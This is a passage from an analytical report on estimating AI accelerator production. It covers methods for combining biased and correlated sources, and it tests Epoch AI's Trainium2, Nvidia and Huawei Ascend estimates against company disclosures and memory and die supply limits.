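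Machine sales are hard to inflate, because a producer would have to spend a great deal on machines to mislead analysts. Sales figures can easily understate capacity, though. EV Group, which makes another important type of bonder, is private and publishes no accounts. Chinese toolmakers are also entering the market, and Epoch AI notes that one of them, Naura, unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026. An upper bound on capacity has to include Chinese machines as well as foreign ones.

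### From delivery to production

Machine sales are better evidence of future output than of present output. A packaging machine ordered in late 2025 might arrive in mid-2026, take months to install and adjust, and help make its first saleable chips in 2027. Orders are the earliest sign, but customers can postpone or cancel them. Revenue is more certain but comes later, and it can reflect old decisions. Some of ASML's Chinese sales in 2025 filled orders from earlier years, as the word "backlog" in Caixin's headline suggests.

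When chipmakers stockpile machines, a year's sales don't match the capacity that factories add that year. Chinese companies have good reason to buy machines before export controls tighten, even if they have nowhere to put them yet. ASM, a Dutch company whose machines deposit thin layers of material on wafers, reported that sales to Chinese memory makers returned to normal in 2025 after "unusually high demand" in 2024 (ASM 2026). ASM does not report how many of the 2024 machines went straight into production.

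Suppose a memory maker buys 20 machines in 2024 and installs 10, then buys only 5 in 2025 and installs another 10. Its purchases have fallen by 75%, but it has added the same capacity in both years and still has 5 machines in storage. An estimator looking only at 2025 sales would conclude that expansion had nearly stopped. A safer way to set an upper bound is to add up all the machines delivered over several years, subtract those that have worn out and assume that the rest could be running. For CXMT, that bound could stay high well after its foreign suppliers report falling sales.

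## Combining conflicting estimates and testing them against later disclosures

An estimator who has worked through revenue, wafers, memory, trade records and machine sales may have half a dozen figures for one year's output, and they will disagree. Averaging them as they stand would mix dies with chips and count one informant several times. A safer order of work is:

1. Align the definitions, so that every figure counts the same thing over the same period.
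2. Trace each figure to its origin.
3. Merge sources that share data or assumptions.
4. Correct for likely bias.
5. Simulate the calculation to see how far errors in the inputs spread the answer.
6. Check the result against physical ceilings.
7. Publish a range, along with the definition and the main assumptions.

### An example with interested sources

Suppose a company tells customers that it shipped "1.8 million processors" last year. Two newspapers and a bank repeat the number. An official who runs export controls says the company shipped 400,000 chips. The company is counting dies, and each of its chips has two, so its claim comes to 900,000 chips. The newspapers and the bank got their number from the company and add no evidence, which leaves the company and the official as the only two sources, both with an interest in the answer.

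A simple model of what each one says is:

report = truth × bias × noise

Bias is the factor by which a source usually overstates or understates, and noise is the part of its error that changes from one estimate to the next. The terms multiply because errors in chip counts are mostly proportional. For example, a price that is 10% too high lowers the estimated count by about 9%, whatever the company's size.

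Say the company's past claims averaged 1.5 times the number that its audited accounts later supported. Dividing by 1.5 gives 600,000 chips. The estimator thinks that the bias could be off by a factor of 1.2 either way and the noise by a factor of 1.3, each with 90% confidence. Multiplying the two factors would exaggerate the uncertainty, because both errors are unlikely to be at their worst in the same direction. If they are independent, the squares of their logarithms add up:

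ln f = √((ln 1.2)² + (ln 1.3)²) = 0.32, so f = 1.38

The 90% interval is therefore 436,000 to 826,000.

Suppose the official has usually reported about 80% of the true number. Correcting for that raises the official's figure from 400,000 to 500,000, which could still be off by a factor of 1.6. The estimator can average the two corrected figures on a logarithmic scale, weighting each by 1 ÷ (ln f)², where f is its error factor. The company's figure gets 68% of the weight and the official's gets 32%. This gives 566,000 chips, with an interval of 435,000 to 738,000. With the same weights, the uncorrected figures would have given 697,000.

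All of this requires a track record for each source. If the estimator knows only that the company exaggerates by up to a factor of two, the true number could be from 450,000 to 900,000, even before allowing for noise. The company's claim is then more useful as a ceiling than as an estimate. Adding more sources with the same bias would not help, because averaging reduces noise but does not remove a shared bias.

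### How much five sources are worth

Copied figures are easy to merge once someone has traced them. Estimates from analysts who do their own calculations but start from the same wafer count are harder to combine, because their errors are partly shared. The correlation *r* measures how closely those errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones.

If *n* sources have errors of the same size and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average is:

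s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

Here s² is the variance of a single source's error. The average of *m* independent sources would have a variance of s² ÷ m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent sources the *n* are worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five sources with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 5 ÷ 3.8, or about 1.3, independent sources. The table shows other cases. Its last column assumes that each source alone could be off by a factor of 1.5 either way.

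| Correlation | What five sources are worth | What any number of sources could be worth | Possible error of the five's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | No limit | Factor of 1.20 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 | Factor of 1.31 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Factor of 1.42 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Factor of 1.50 |

If the sources' errors have a correlation of 0.7, a sixth source of the same kind would raise the effective number of independent sources from 1.32 to 1.33. A source whose errors were uncorrelated with theirs would raise it to 2.32, if the estimator weighted it correctly. One teardown or audited count can therefore improve the estimate more than several additional analysts' notes.

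The correlation between the sources' errors is the share of the error variance that they have in common. Suppose several analysts use one supplier's wafer count, which could be off by a factor of 1.4, and each adds a separate yield estimate that could be off by a factor of 1.25. The squared logarithms of these factors are 0.113 for the shared error and 0.050 for the separate one, so the correlation is 0.113 ÷ 0.163, or about 0.7. An estimator rarely knows these factors, but a rough guess is better than assuming that the correlation is zero.

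Epoch AI supports its estimates of packaging and memory use with figures from five outside groups: JP Morgan, SemiWiki, TrendForce, Global Semi Research and GFHK. It calls them independent, but TrendForce and SemiWiki also supplied capacity figures for its model. Some of the matches are close. JP Morgan put Nvidia's CoWoS use in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, against Epoch AI's 187,000, and Global Semi Research put Google's 2025 use at about 80,000, against 81,000. Each estimate probably has an error well above 3%, so the agreement may come from shared inputs as well as good work. Nobody has measured the correlation among the five, but if it were 0.7, together they would provide little more information than one source.

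### When the scarcest input is uncertain

The scarcest input limits maximum output, so calculating that output from the best guess for each input will usually give too high an answer. Suppose the median estimates of a company's dies, packaging slots and memory are each enough for a million chips, and the errors in the three estimates are independent. The company can make a million chips only if all three inputs reach their medians, and the chance of that is one in eight.

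The median output is the number of chips that the three inputs together have a 50% chance of supporting. Each input must therefore have a 79.4% chance of being sufficient, since 0.794³ is 0.5. If each input estimate could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the median output is about 817,000 chips, 18% below the estimate based on the three inputs' medians.

The median of the minimum can never be above the minimum of the medians, because the smallest input is never larger than any of the others. How far below it falls depends on the case:

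| Median supply, in chips | Median output |
|---|---|
| Three inputs at 1 million each | 817,000 |
| Two inputs at 1 million each, the third plentiful | 874,000 |
| Memory for 1 million, dies for 1.5 million, packaging for 2 million | 985,000 |
| Three inputs at 1 million each, with errors that move together exactly | 1 million |

The correction matters most when an estimator can't tell which input is scarcest. If memory is clearly the bottleneck, using the median for memory alone is almost right.

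### What a simulation can and cannot do

Few estimates are simple enough to work out by hand this way, so estimators usually use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws the inputs at random thousands of times, as in the packaging model described earlier. The middle result is the median, and the 5th and 95th percentiles mark the ends of the 90% interval. In a calculation of maximum output, the computer takes the smallest input in every draw, which automatically corrects for the problem above.

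Epoch AI, for example, estimates the price of Nvidia's B300 by adding a premium of 10 to 20% to a B200 price of $33,000 to $42,000. Combining the extremes would give $36,300 to $50,400. Treating the base price and the premium as independent gives a narrower range of $38,000 to $49,000, because their extremes rarely coincide.

This narrowing is justified only if the errors are unrelated. The total for the Nvidia quarter worked through earlier was 1.26 million chips. If each of the three price ranges is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the total is about 1.16 million to 1.36 million. If the three prices are all too high or all too low, the interval widens to nearly the full range of 1.11 million to 1.44 million. Epoch AI's shorter analysis of chip components draws every input independently, so errors with a common cause may cancel out in the simulation when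 they would add up in reality.

More draws make a simulation's percentiles more precise, but they cannot reveal a false assumption shared by all the input ranges. With 10,000 draws, the estimated 5th percentile almost certainly lies between the 4th and 6th percentiles implied by those ranges, and a million draws would only locate it more exactly. If the American agencies had simulated Soviet missile production in August 1960, every draw would still have rested on the assumption that the Soviets meant to deploy the SS-6 widely.

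Physical limits on production can expose some of these mistakes because they rest on different evidence. Suppose the invented company had enough memory for at most 650,000 chips. About 19% of the draws behind the estimate of 566,000 would exceed that limit. Discarding them lowers the median to 544,000 and changes the interval to 428,000–636,000. This cut-off makes sense only if 650,000 is a high estimate of how many chips the memory supply allows. If it is a central estimate, the simulation should draw the limit from a range too.

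The published range should also cover credible figures that the estimator has no good reason to reject. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays $9,800 to $14,700 for a TPUv7. The Information reported $12,000 and one analyst estimated $13,000, but a semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000. That firm's prices for three older TPUs closely match Epoch AI's, so its v7 figure is hard to dismiss. At $8,000, the same budget would buy 50% more chips than at Epoch AI's middle estimate of $12,000.

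### Trainium2: an estimate made before the answer came out

Companies sometimes disclose a number after outsiders have estimated it, which is the best test of an estimation method. In early January 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 accelerators. On 5 February, Amazon announced that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". The estimate was about 1.8 times the disclosed number.

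Epoch AI had worked from two data centres that Amazon was building for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier. Using satellite images and Amazon's statements, it now puts about 714,000 Trainium2s in New Carlisle, Indiana, and 320,000 in Madison, Mississippi, at the end of 2025. The remaining steps are:

all Trainium2s = chips at the two sites ÷ the sites' share of Anthropic's chips ÷ Anthropic's share of all the chips

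Epoch AI uses 70 to 85% for the sites' share and 60 to 90% for Anthropic's. The midpoints give about 1.8 million chips, and Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. That interval contains the disclosed 1.4 million, but this is weak support for the method because Epoch AI published this version after Amazon's announcement. Before the announcement, it had published a figure of 2.5 million.

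If Epoch AI's count of 1.03 million Trainium2s at the two sites is correct, a total of 1.4 million would mean that the sites hold 74% of all Trainium2s. Epoch AI's assumptions imply a share of only 58% at their midpoints and 76.5% at most. Amazon later said that Anthropic's Claude models run on "more than one million" Trainium2s, which suggests that the site count may be too high. If Anthropic had only slightly more than a million, and 70 to 85% of them were at the two sites, those sites held roughly 700,000 to 900,000 chips. But "more than one million" could also mean 1.2 million, in which case the site count could be right.

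Confusion about which sites Project Rainier covers may have contributed. The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* (2025) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave a figure of 500,000 chips for the project and said it was planned to reach a million by the end of the year. Epoch AI applies both numbers to New Carlisle alone. If the planned million covered the whole project, the top of Epoch AI's range for New Carlisle already includes the chips in Madison, and adding the two sites would count some chips twice.

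Combining sources would have reduced the error. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that 2025 production was about four times that of 2024, which implies 275,000 chips in 2024 and a two-year total of 1.375 million. The geometric mean of that total and Epoch AI's 2.5 million is 1.85 million, about a third too high. Choosing the Morgan Stanley forecast is easy now that the answer is known, but in January 2026 it was almost a year old, and another analyst firm, Omdia, had estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and older Inferentia chips in 2024 alone.

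Amazon's number is also uncertain, because "landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the announcement came five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch AI allows about 10% for these doubts. Amazon also benefits from making its chip business look large. If it exaggerated, the true total was below 1.4 million and Epoch AI's first estimate was even further off.

In March 2026, Epoch AI adopted Amazon's figure and cut its own estimate to about 1.4 million, so the agreement between the two is not independent evidence that the figure is right.

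### Hopper and Blackwell

Epoch AI's revenue model for Nvidia did better. In late 2025 Jensen Huang said how many Hoppers (H100s and H200s) and Blackwells the company had shipped outside China by October. The table compares his numbers with Epoch AI's, after halving his 6 million Blackwell dies:

| | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's disclosure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
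| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

Without the correction for dies, the model would seem to have missed more than half of the Blackwells.

If Huang was rounding to the nearest million, his Hopper figure could mean 3.5 million to 4.5 million, a range that includes Epoch AI's result. Rounding cannot explain the Blackwell gap, because Epoch AI's 2.54 million chips contain about 5.1 million dies, which rounds to 5 million, not 6 million.

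Epoch AI's Hopper count is too high and its Blackwell count too low, so it may have credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. That could explain about half of the gap. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, another 460,000 Blackwells would have brought in about $18 billion, while the 300,000 extra Hoppers account for only about $8.5 billion. Lower Blackwell prices could explain the rest. The model's Blackwell revenue is roughly $100 billion, and dividing it among 3 million chips gives about $33,000 each, the bottom of the price range for a B200. Some buyers did get cheaper versions, which the model misses because it prices every chip as part of a complete Nvidia system and leaves out the weaker B100.

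Epoch AI adjusted its prices to fit Huang's count, so the Hopper result is not an independent test. Huang also said that Hopper had earned $100 billion, which works out to $25,000 a chip. Epoch AI calculates about $126 billion, which is 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. Its estimate therefore closely matches Huang's count only at the higher price.

Epoch AI did not adjust its estimate to remove the Blackwell mismatch, which makes that comparison more informative. But it already knew Huang's number when it released its database in January 2026. Only the Trainium2 estimate came before the disclosure it was tested against, and it had by far the largest error. Because that estimate used a different method, it is weak evidence of how well the revenue model would do in a blind test.

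Huang has an obvious interest in reporting large numbers. If he overstated both the Hopper and Blackwell totals by 10%, the true totals were about 3.6 million Hoppers and 2.7 million Blackwells. Epoch AI's Hopper count would then be 18% too high and its Blackwell count only 7% too low. His possible exaggeration therefore cannot explain both errors.

### Further tests from 2026

Amazon published more figures with its results for the first quarter of 2026, saying that it had "landed 2.1 million+ AI chips over the past 12 months" and that more than half were Trainium, which means more than 1.05 million Trainiums. Epoch AI's estimates for the same four quarters are 250,000, 290,000, 335,000 and 390,000, a total of 1.265 million, or 60% of the 2.1 million.

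This test is easy to pass, since any total between about 1.05 million and 2.1 million would pass, but Epoch AI's original estimate would probably have failed. Scaling the four quarters up to match a total of 2.5 million instead of 1.4 million gives 2.26 million Trainiums, more than the 2.1 million AI chips of all makes that Amazon reported. The new disclosure therefore supports the total of 1.4 million, although both disclosures come from Amazon.

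Wallstreetcn's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026) quotes Jassy as saying on Amazon's third-quarter call that the company installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. That is roughly 2.25 million a year, or 570,000 a quarter, again counting all makes. This rate limits how far the earlier trend can be extended. Epoch AI's Trainium2 estimates grow by about 17% a quarter. Two more quarters of that growth would raise the 390,000 to about 534,000, leaving room for hardly any Nvidia GPUs. Either unit growth slowed, perhaps because Amazon was moving to the newer Trainium3, or installation lagged behind deliveries.

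Meta's disclosure tests Epoch AI's decision to leave out smaller chip designers. In March 2026 Meta said it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA accelerators. Epoch AI thinks most of them are older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing capacity. Even 900,000 chips at a quarter of an H100 each would add only about 1% to the 20 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's database. This is consistent with its view that the designers it leaves out account for less than a tenth of the total.

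The Nvidia figures that estimators need may become harder to get. In May 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that it would divide its data-centre revenue by type of customer. It still gave compute revenue of $60.4 billion and networking revenue of $14.8 billion for that quarter, but called them "previous sub-markets". If it stops publishing them, estimators will have to guess the split between compute and networking. Networking rose from about 13% of data-centre revenue a year earlier to 20% in that quarter. Applying the old share to the new total would overstate compute revenue, and therefore the number of chips, by about 9%.

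### Calibration

Well-calibrated 90% intervals contain the true value about nine times in ten. For Epoch AI's chip counts, the top of a typical interval is about twice the bottom. An interval that wide around its first Trainium2 estimate would run from about 1.8 million to 3.5 million and would not contain the disclosed number. Intervals of the same width around its Hopper and Blackwell counts would contain Nvidia's figures.

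One miss in three tests is too little evidence to judge whether an estimator's 90% intervals are well calibrated. A perfectly calibrated estimator would miss at least once in three tests 27% of the time, while an estimator whose intervals contained the truth only half the time would still have a 50% chance of missing no more than once. Twenty independent tests would provide much stronger evidence, because a calibrated estimator would miss five or more of them only about 4% of the time. Estimators can make such tests possible by keeping the original estimate and its interval on record when they revise it, and by excluding any comparison in which they adjusted the model to fit the disclosed figure.

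The Trainium2 error also suggests using wider intervals for untested methods. Epoch AI's first attempt to count chips from data centres was off by a factor of 1.8, but an interval whose top is twice its bottom allows for an error of only about a factor of 1.4 in either direction.

Companies are more likely to publish figures when the news is good. Amazon announced its Trainium2 total when it had sold all the available capacity, while Intel stopped reporting Gaudi sales after missing its target. Disclosures therefore mostly test estimates for successful products, and an estimator who regularly overestimates struggling ones might never find out. Estimates for Huawei are even harder to test, because it publishes no reliable counts for any of its products.

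## A worked case: how many Ascend chips Huawei makes

Without a reliable count from Huawei, outsiders can test an estimate of Ascend output only against other estimates and against the dies and memory Huawei could have obtained. The second test is more useful because many of the other estimates are partly based on one another.

### The published figures

Epoch AI collected several second-hand estimates for 2024 and 2025 from the Chinese business news site 36kr, the investment research firm Bernstein, the Financial Times and Bloomberg. The scenarios in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) come from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank arguing that the United States should keep its export controls. It published them in December 2025, a week after the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Tom's Hardware and a letter from the House Select Committee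 on China (2025) relay press reporting that officials weighing the H200 decision expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds that year.

| Source | Published | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | By early 2026 | 200,000 910Bs | | | Unclear |
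| 36kr | By early 2026 | 400,000 910Bs | | | Shipments |
| Bernstein | By early 2026 | 450,000 910Bs | 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs | | Unclear |
| Commerce Department | June 2025 | | At most 200,000 | | Production capacity |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 507,000, mostly 910Bs | 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | Finished chips; for 2026, only those with Chinese HBM |
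| Bloomberg | By December 2025 | | 300,000 910Cs | 600,000 910Cs | For 2026, Huawei's plans |
| Council on Foreign Relations | December 2025 | | 400,000 910Cs | 1 million, half of them 910Cs | Middle scenario for production |
| White House officials | December 2025 | | | "A few million" 910Cs | Capacity |
| Wall Street Journal | In or before 2026 | | | 1.5 million | Expected shipments |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs | 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs | 1.5 million | Production, with memory from any source |

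Apart from the Financial Times, the sources roughly agree about 2024. For 2025, Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 covers only 910Cs and is close to Bernstein's figure for that chip. Patel and colleagues' total of 805,000 is close to Bernstein's 700,000, but they expect almost twice as many 910Cs. Because each 910C needs two dies, their estimate requires 39% more dies than Bernstein's. At the chip speeds used earlier, it also implies 46% more computing capacity.

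The Council on Foreign Relations seems to have misread one of its sources. It attributes to SemiAnalysis a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, and describes its own high scenario of 800,000 as "double the highest public estimates". But three months earlier, in SemiAnalysis's report, Patel and colleagues had estimated 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. The Council may have been using another SemiAnalysis publication, but its "very aggressive" case for 2025 was about the same as the central estimate of the most detailed public source.

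### What the official figure could mean

Kessler gave his figure to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on 12 June 2025. Nimitz Tech's *Hearing 6-12-25* (2025) shows that the hearing covered both export controls and his bureau's budget. He put capacity "at or below 200,000" and projected that "most or all of that will be delivered to companies within China", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*.

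Bloomberg Law's "just 200,000" turned that ceiling into a point estimate, but Kessler himself blurred the distinction between capacity and chips produced by speaking of capacity as something to be delivered. That statement also does not limit the figure to chips with Chinese parts.

Confusing dies with chips can't explain why the official's number is so low. The 805,000 chips that Patel and colleagues expected contain about 1.46 million dies, so counting dies would have given him a higher number than theirs. The difference between production and shipments can't explain much of the gap either, unless Huawei was selling several hundred thousand chips from stock.

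Epoch AI's suggestion that Kessler counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain is also hard to reconcile with CXMT's accounts, discussed earlier. At the assumed price, those accounts are consistent with at most about 240,000 HBM stacks in 2025, or 5.8 million gigabytes. That is enough for 45,000 910Cs or 90,000 910Bs, even if every package works. A count of wholly Chinese chips should therefore have been far below 200,000, and "at or below" would be an accurate but odd way to describe it.

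If Kessler was using a narrow definition, it seems more likely that he was counting chips with processor dies made in China, whatever memory they had. Whether this reconciles his estimate with the others depends on how many dies Huawei got from TSMC and how many from SMIC.

### TSMC's dies and SMIC's capacity

Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis estimates that the resulting stock was 2.9 million dies, while CSIS's sources put it at over 2 million.

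The money is consistent with either count. If 50 to 70% of the dies worked, 2.9 million good ones would have taken 54,000 to 75,000 wafers, at $6,600 to $9,300 each. Two million would have taken 37,000 to 52,000 wafers, at $9,600 to $13,500 each. Both price ranges are believable for TSMC's 7 nm process, since they lie between Epoch AI's prices for 3 nm wafers and the average for TSMC's older processes.

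Either stock was large compared with what Huawei needed. By SemiAnalysis's counts, the Ascends of 2024 and 2025 contain about 2 million dies. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work, which raises the number of dies needed to 2.5 million. The larger TSMC stock could therefore have supplied every Ascend in both years without any dies from SMIC.

So 200,000 and 805,000 could both be right. If SMIC supplied the dies for 200,000 910Cs in 2025 and stockpiled TSMC dies went into the rest, Kessler would be correct about Chinese production and Patel and colleagues about the total. The teardown that found TSMC dies in several 910Cs fits this account.

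However, Patel and colleagues would not accept even a narrow reading of Kessler's figure. They reject the official 200,000 because they expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Reading the figure narrowly therefore only moves the disagreement from Huawei's output to SMIC's.

The two views of SMIC have very different implications for how many dies Huawei had left at the end of 2025. The table subtracts the 2.5 million it needed and ignores any that SMIC made in 2024:

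| | SMIC made 0.5 million dies in 2025 | SMIC made 2.5 million dies in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC stock of 2.9 million | 0.9 million left | 2.9 million left |
| TSMC stock of 2 million | None left | 2 million left |

Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for its most advanced processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues say that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". This cannot be right, because a wafer has room for about 77 of the 910C's dies, so 20,000 wafers would hold 1.5 million even if none had a defect. They may have meant millions a year. At a 30% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would give about 5.5 million working dies a year, enough for 2.2 million 910Cs after packaging losses, so their conclusion that SMIC has enough capacity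 still holds.

Their figures for 2025 are hard to reconcile too. They say that with enough HBM, Huawei would have made 1,175,000 Ascends that year, but they expected SMIC's dies alone to be enough for almost 1.5 million.

By the same arithmetic, the dies for 200,000 910Cs would take only about 1,800 wafers a month, or 4% of SMIC's advanced capacity. If SMIC made no more than that, its yields must have been very low or it must have used most of its wafers for something else. Patel and colleagues give some support to both explanations, describing SMIC's yields as poor and saying it gave Ascend a fairly small share of its wafers because phone processors, which are smaller, made more business sense.

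The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, has less processing power on paper than the 910C, and suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the earlier chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950 because SMIC's yields on large ones were low. Both explanations imply that SMIC struggled to make the 910C's dies, which favours a low estimate of its 2025 output, but neither includes a number.

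### How much foreign memory was left

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold China 11.4 million HBM stacks directly. About 7 million of them arrived in December 2024, after the United States announced its controls on HBM on 2 December and before exporters had to comply at the end of the month. Other suppliers and routes bring the total to 13 million stacks.

At eight stacks each, 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, as Patel and colleagues say. That assumes that Huawei got all of them and that no package failed. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% and that 80% of packages worked, and then subtracts the memory in chips that Huawei had already made:

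| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China's stockpile | 13 million stacks × 16 GB | 208 million GB |
| Huawei's share | 208 million × 80% | 166.4 million GB |
| Memory in finished 910Bs | 300,000 × 64 GB | 19.2 million GB |
| Memory in finished 910Cs | 610,000 × 128 GB | 78.1 million GB |
| Memory used, including failed packages | 97.3 million ÷ 80% | 121.6 million GB |
| Memory left for 2026 | 166.4 million − 121.6 million | 44.8 million GB |
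| 910Cs it could support | 44.8 million × 80% ÷ 128 GB | 280,000 |

The 280,000 figure comes from a small difference between two large numbers, so modest errors in either have a big effect. If Huawei got 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, it started with 145.6 million gigabytes and had 24 million left, enough for only 150,000 910Cs. At a share of about 58%, nothing would be left. Huawei's share is Epoch AI's assumption, and there is no public record of how the Chinese buyers divided the stacks.

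The estimate also depends on which chips used the stockpile. Epoch AI subtracts only the stacks used in chips that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025, because it assumes China built up the 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024. But Patel and colleagues describe the 13 million as everything China had procured, and more than 4 million of Samsung's stacks arrived outside the final rush. Some of those may have gone into chips made earlier in 2024. If the 13 million stacks had to supply all the Ascends made in 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI's chip counts would leave enough for 90,000 910Cs, and SemiAnalysis's slightly higher counts would leave enough for about 36,000.

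| Assumption changed | 910Cs that the remaining memory could support |
|---|---|
| None | 280,000 |
| Huawei got 90% of the stacks | 410,000 |
| Huawei got 70% of the stacks | 150,000 |
| 70% of packages worked | 150,000 |
| There were 10% fewer stacks | 176,000 |
| The stacks supplied all Ascends in 2024 and 2025, on Epoch AI's counts | 90,000 |
| The same, on SemiAnalysis's counts | 36,000 |

The last row helps explain why Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. They and Epoch AI both start from 13 million stacks, and their answers depend mainly on how they account for 2024.

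### Building the estimate for 2026

The forecast of a few million 910Cs in 2026 fails a memory check. Two million, surely the least that "a few million" could mean, would need 20 million HBM stacks at an 80% packaging yield. China's entire stockpile of foreign HBM was 13 million stacks, and Huawei had used most of its share by then. The forecast makes more sense as an estimate of how many processors SMIC could supply. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for all the available dies, and about 300,000 without foreign memory. White House officials may have seen a number for die capacity and treated it as a forecast of finished chips.

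Epoch AI gets from about 300,000 to 1.5 million mostly by adding chips whose memory comes from other sources. Its median estimate has five parts. The table converts each one to H100-equivalents, at 0.79 for a 910C (780 ÷ 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits) and 0.505 for either 950 (1,000 ÷ 1,979 trillion at 8 bits):

| Chip and memory | Chips | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
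| 950PR, with slower memory that is probably not HBM | 750,000 | 379,000 | Press report of Huawei's target |
| 910C, with the remaining stockpile | 280,000 | 221,000 | The subtraction above |
| 910C, with stockpile saved by smuggling in 2025 | 150,000 | 118,000 | Speculative |
| 950DT, with HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 | Forecasts of wafer production |
| 950DT, with HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 | Speculative |
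| Total | 1.5 million | 880,000 | |

The two speculative parts depend on the reading of distributors' revenue described earlier. One also rests on an awkward assumption about which memory fits which chip. Epoch AI argues that the old HBM2E stacks do not suit the 950DT, so Huawei will put the remaining stacks into 910Cs. It then assumes that the memory smuggled in 2025 was HBM3 or HBM3E and that Huawei used it in that year's 910Cs, which left more HBM2E for 2026. But if the 950DT cannot take HBM2E, it is not obvious that the 910C, which had HBM2E when TechInsights examined it, could take HBM3 or HBM3E.

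Without the smuggled memory, the total falls to 1.27 million chips, or about 720,000 H100-equivalents. Using the lowest estimate of the remaining stockpile as well would lower it to about 1.03 million.

SMIC could probably make enough dies for all the 950s. The 1.07 million in the table need about 2.7 million dies, allowing for packaging losses, and each die is much smaller than the 910C's. Even at a 30% yield, they would take about 5,400 wafers a month, or a tenth of SMIC's average advanced capacity in 2026. The 430,000 910Cs are less certain. They need nearly 1.1 million large dies, more than Huawei had left if SMIC made only 0.5 million in 2025. In that case, SMIC would have had to keep making the large dies, which it apparently found difficult.

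### What the Wall Street Journal's figure adds

Epoch AI says its median is close to the Wall Street Journal's 1.5 million, but the two figures may partly share an origin. Half of Epoch AI's total is Huawei's target of 750,000 950PRs, which Tom's Hardware reported, and the Wall Street Journal's number is also what Huawei expects. If both reports go back to the same plan, only the other 750,000 chips, which Epoch AI calculated from memory supply, could provide independent confirmation.

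Even that half of the calculation depends heavily on one research firm, SemiAnalysis, which supplied the figure of 13 million stacks, the forecast of CXMT's wafers, most of the evidence for how many 910Cs Huawei had already made, and the allegations behind the smuggling estimate. Epoch AI added the 80% share, the 80% packaging yield, the division of CXMT's output and the timing corrections. An error in the stack count would therefore affect both firms' estimates.

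Depending on which row of the earlier table is right and whether smuggling continued, the chips other than the 950PR could number from about 280,000 to 880,000, which would put the total between 1.03 million and 1.63 million. A press figure of 1.1 million or 1.6 million would therefore have fitted some reasonable set of assumptions just as well. Epoch AI knew of the Wall Street Journal's figure when it published its own, and an outsider can't tell whether that influenced its assumptions.

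The press figure is still evidence against the lowest forecasts, because a company that expects to ship 1.5 million chips presumably believes it can find memory for them. But the figure is a target, and Huawei may well miss it.

Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM now looks too high for 2026. Tom's Hardware reported after CXMT's quarterly results on 30 October 2026 that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. But Huawei has been selling the chip. UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026) reports that large-scale deployment of the 950DT began in August, ahead of the original fourth-quarter schedule, although Huawei does not expect to supply the large systems built from it in volume until the end of the year or early 2027. If Chinese HBM was not ready when deployment began, the first 950DTs probably used memory from elsewhere.

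Demand for the 950DT is easier to see than supply. UDN reports that some recent customers will have to wait until the second half of 2027. According to Inc. Russia (2026), Huawei raised the price by 60%, citing a shortage of components, and DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI counts for 2026, but the report gives no delivery date. Long queues and high prices would be consistent with Huawei making either 50,000 or 320,000. If it made 100,000 in 2026, Epoch AI's total for all Ascend chips would fall to 1.28 million.

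### The comparison with Nvidia

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia's chips are also nearly seven times as fast on average. Its expected production comes to 23 million H100-equivalents, while Huawei's comes to 880,000, or 3.8% of Nvidia's total. At the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, that percentage reaches only 6%.

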